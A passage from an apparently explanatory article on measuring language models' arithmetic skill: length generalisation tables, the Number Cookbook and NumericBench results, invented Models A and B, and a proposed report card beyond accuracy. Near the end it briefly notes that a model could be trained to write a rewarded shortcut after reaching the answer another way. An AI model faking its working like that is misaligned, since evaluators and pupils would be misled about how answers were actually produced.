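| Model and training | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
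|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, number information | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, number information | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, number information | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
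| Qwen3-0.6B, column marks | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

Occasional errors in single columns can't explain these drops. A model that made only such errors and got 94.4% of 15-digit sums right would still get nearly 94% of 17-digit sums right. These models may have learned how long an answer usually is as well as how to add, and that would also make them fail on longer sums.

Someone who chose between versions of Qwen3-0.6B by their accuracy on familiar lengths would pick the wrong one for longer sums. The version with number information scores about 7 points higher than the version with column marks within the training range, but the version with column marks scores more than three times as high at the longest lengths.

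A probe can't replace these tests. Just before the plain-text version of Llama-3.2-1B wrote its answer, a probe identified the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The model wrote the answer from left to right, so it may not have needed that digit yet. Adding number information to the model raised the probe's accuracy to 84.8%, but the model still failed almost completely on numbers three or four digits longer than those in training.

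Barman and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B whether every number in a list was positive and told it to scan from left to right until it found one that wasn't. The instruction helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew.

The researchers describe their experiments as narrow and say that other training methods or tools might extend the range further. The original word problems may have been in the models' training text, and the new ones had no independent review. The models tested are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of what an accuracy score can hide than of what current models lack.

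### Broader tests of basic numeracy

A benchmark can also reveal more by covering more kinds of task. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 tasks from school curricula with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation to make 41 tests. One test asks for a sum without carrying, so that 12,345 and 34,567 give 46,802 instead of 46,912. A model that passes this test but fails ordinary addition probably has trouble with carrying.

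The benchmark also measures how wrong an answer is. A model that forgets a carry and gives 302 for 147 + 255 scores zero on exact match, but two of its three digits are right and the length is correct. GPT-4o got nearly all short whole-number additions right. The leading models tested, including GPT-4o, averaged less than 20% on fractions and scientific notation, even with numbers of one to four digits. But they had to answer without written working, and many people would struggle to add 8/7 and 3/5 that way.

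*Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced NumericBench, which places numbers in long lists, weather records, share prices and strings of letters. In one task, models count the numbers in a string such as "effV2x98o7Lo", which contains three (2, 98 and 7). On 50-character strings, GPT-4o was right 18% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 13%. Li and colleagues conclude that models are bad at distinguishing numbers from text, but the models may have recognised the numbers and miscounted them.

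On the benchmark's multiple-choice tasks, GPT-4o's scores ranged from 64% for comparing weather readings to 12% for summarising lists of numbers, where guessing would get 12.5%. Three undergraduates scored 100% on every task except continuing number sequences, where they got 53%. An average would hide these differences, but even the separate scores count only right answers.

Ni's survey separates knowing a numeral's value from executing operations. Ni ran both benchmarks and *GSM-Symbolic* on newer models. The models averaged 19 points higher on tasks about value than on operations, and the gap was 27 points when the numbers were longer than usual. This may be only because the operations were harder. The categories also overlap, since converting 3/4 to a decimal counts as knowing its value but usually requires division.

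Changes in the ranking are better evidence that no single score is enough:

| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, minimal thinking | Gemini 3, high thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number Cookbook*, usual lengths | 76.6% | 82.2% | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| *Number Cookbook*, longer numbers | 40.2% | 50.0% | 63.4% | 85.0% |
| NumericBench, arithmetic | 84.2% | 71.0% | 77.0% | 77.2% |
| *GSM-Symbolic* | 96.8% | 75.7% | 26.4% | 78.2% |

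GPT-5.4 comes last on *Number Cookbook* and first on the other two. But the *GSM-Symbolic* scores are suspicious. Qwen3-8B, a far weaker model, solved 90% of similar problems from Barman and colleagues, so Gemini 3's 26% probably has more to do with how it wrote its answers or how software read them than with its ability to solve the problems. Claude also did better when the problems contained an extra clause, which should have made them harder.

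More thinking raised Gemini 3's accuracy on longer numbers by 22 points, but lowered it by 6 points on the usual lengths and used 21 times as many tokens. So a score means little unless the ranking also includes how much thinking the model was allowed.

### Two invented models with 90% accuracy

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes plain failure from performance that looks adequate but is unstable. An average can hide both instability and poor judgment. As an invented example, suppose two models each answer 1,000 additions, made up of 500 pairs with the same numbers in both orders. Each model also classifies 100 strong items and 100 control items by whether a clearly defined shortcut would work on them.

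| Invented result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Additions right | 90% | 90% |
| Pairs right in both orders | 90% | 80% |
| Pairs right in only one order | 0% | 20% |
| Pairs wrong in both orders | 10% | 0% |
| YES on strong items | 95% | 95% |
| YES on control items (false alarms) | 10% | 90% |

The gap between strong items and control items is 85 points for Model A and 5 points for Model B. Model A would be the better choice for deciding when to use a shortcut, but an accuracy ranking would rank them equally.

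The results for order are less one-sided. B can solve every pair in at least one order, so someone who asked for both orders and compared the answers would catch all of its mistakes. The same check might catch none of A's, because A could give the same wrong answer twice.

Repeated runs would also be needed to show whether order affects B's answers, because random errors at 90% accuracy would produce nearly as many pairs that B gets right in only one order.

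### What a fuller report card would list

These differences suggest a report card with six entries:

| Entry | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of attempts with the right answer, with the prompt, tools and amount of thinking stated |
| Consistency | Share of questions right in every attempt, and share of pairs that repeatedly fail in only one order |
| Judgment | YES rate on strong items minus YES rate on control items, with the shortcut defined |
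| Choice of method | Shortcut usage rate on strong items and on control items, without a hint |
| Working | Share of right answers whose written steps are sound and lead to the answer |
| Transfer | Change in accuracy with new numbers, longer numbers and other notations |

Models with the same accuracy can differ widely in consistency. Suppose a model makes five independent attempts at each question. If it has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, it will get all five attempts right on about 59% of the questions (0.9⁵). If it always solves 90% of the questions and always fails the rest, it will get all five right on 90% of them. Any other model with 90% average accuracy will fall between these two figures.

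A program can mark accuracy, consistency, judgment and transfer. People or another model must read the solutions to assess choice of method and working, and Zhuang and colleagues' judge shows how easily this kind of marking can fail to count exact shortcuts. Even a benchmark that is marked automatically can be expensive to run when the questions are long. Li and colleagues estimated that the input alone for one run of their benchmark on OpenAI's o1 would cost at least $3,960 at early 2025 prices, or almost $20,000 for five attempts.

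### When the omission matters

The omission matters most in tutoring. A model that accepts the same shortcut for 98 × 14 and 73 × 14 would teach a pupil a bad habit. Qwen3-32B got 55,900 + 40,560 right, but someone learning addition from its steps would learn to write zeros.

A model that checks other people's work also needs to judge their methods. If a pupil writes 98 × 14 = 1,400 − 28 = 1,382, an accurate solver can tell that the answer is wrong, but the pupil would also benefit from hearing that the method was good. A checker that accepted only the school method would mark down a pupil whose approach showed a better understanding of the problem.

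Estimating without a tool requires a sense of how large numbers are. Someone reading a report on a phone may want to know at once whether 534.6 × 0.545 could be 29. Even with a calculator, a rough estimate can catch a misplaced decimal point in the input that the calculator wouldn't flag. Accuracy on exact calculations doesn't show whether a model would catch such an error.

For routine calculation, accuracy is often enough. Ni recommends that models write code for a separate program to run when doing important calculations in finance, engineering and medicine. The model still has to pick out the right numbers and set up the right equation, but it doesn't need to treat 98 as close to 100.

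Accuracy also has advantages that a broader evaluation would partly lose. Anyone can check whether 1,372 is right without agreeing on what counts as a shortcut. Researchers can compare thousands of answers with little effort and track progress over many years. Right answers to new questions are also harder to fake than a good method. If a leaderboard gave points for shortcuts, developers could train a model to write 1,400 − 28 after finding the answer another way.

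A payroll office that uses a model to write spreadsheet formulas mainly needs to know how often those formulas give the right pay. The most useful test would measure the model's accuracy on the office's own payroll questions, including the difficult ones.
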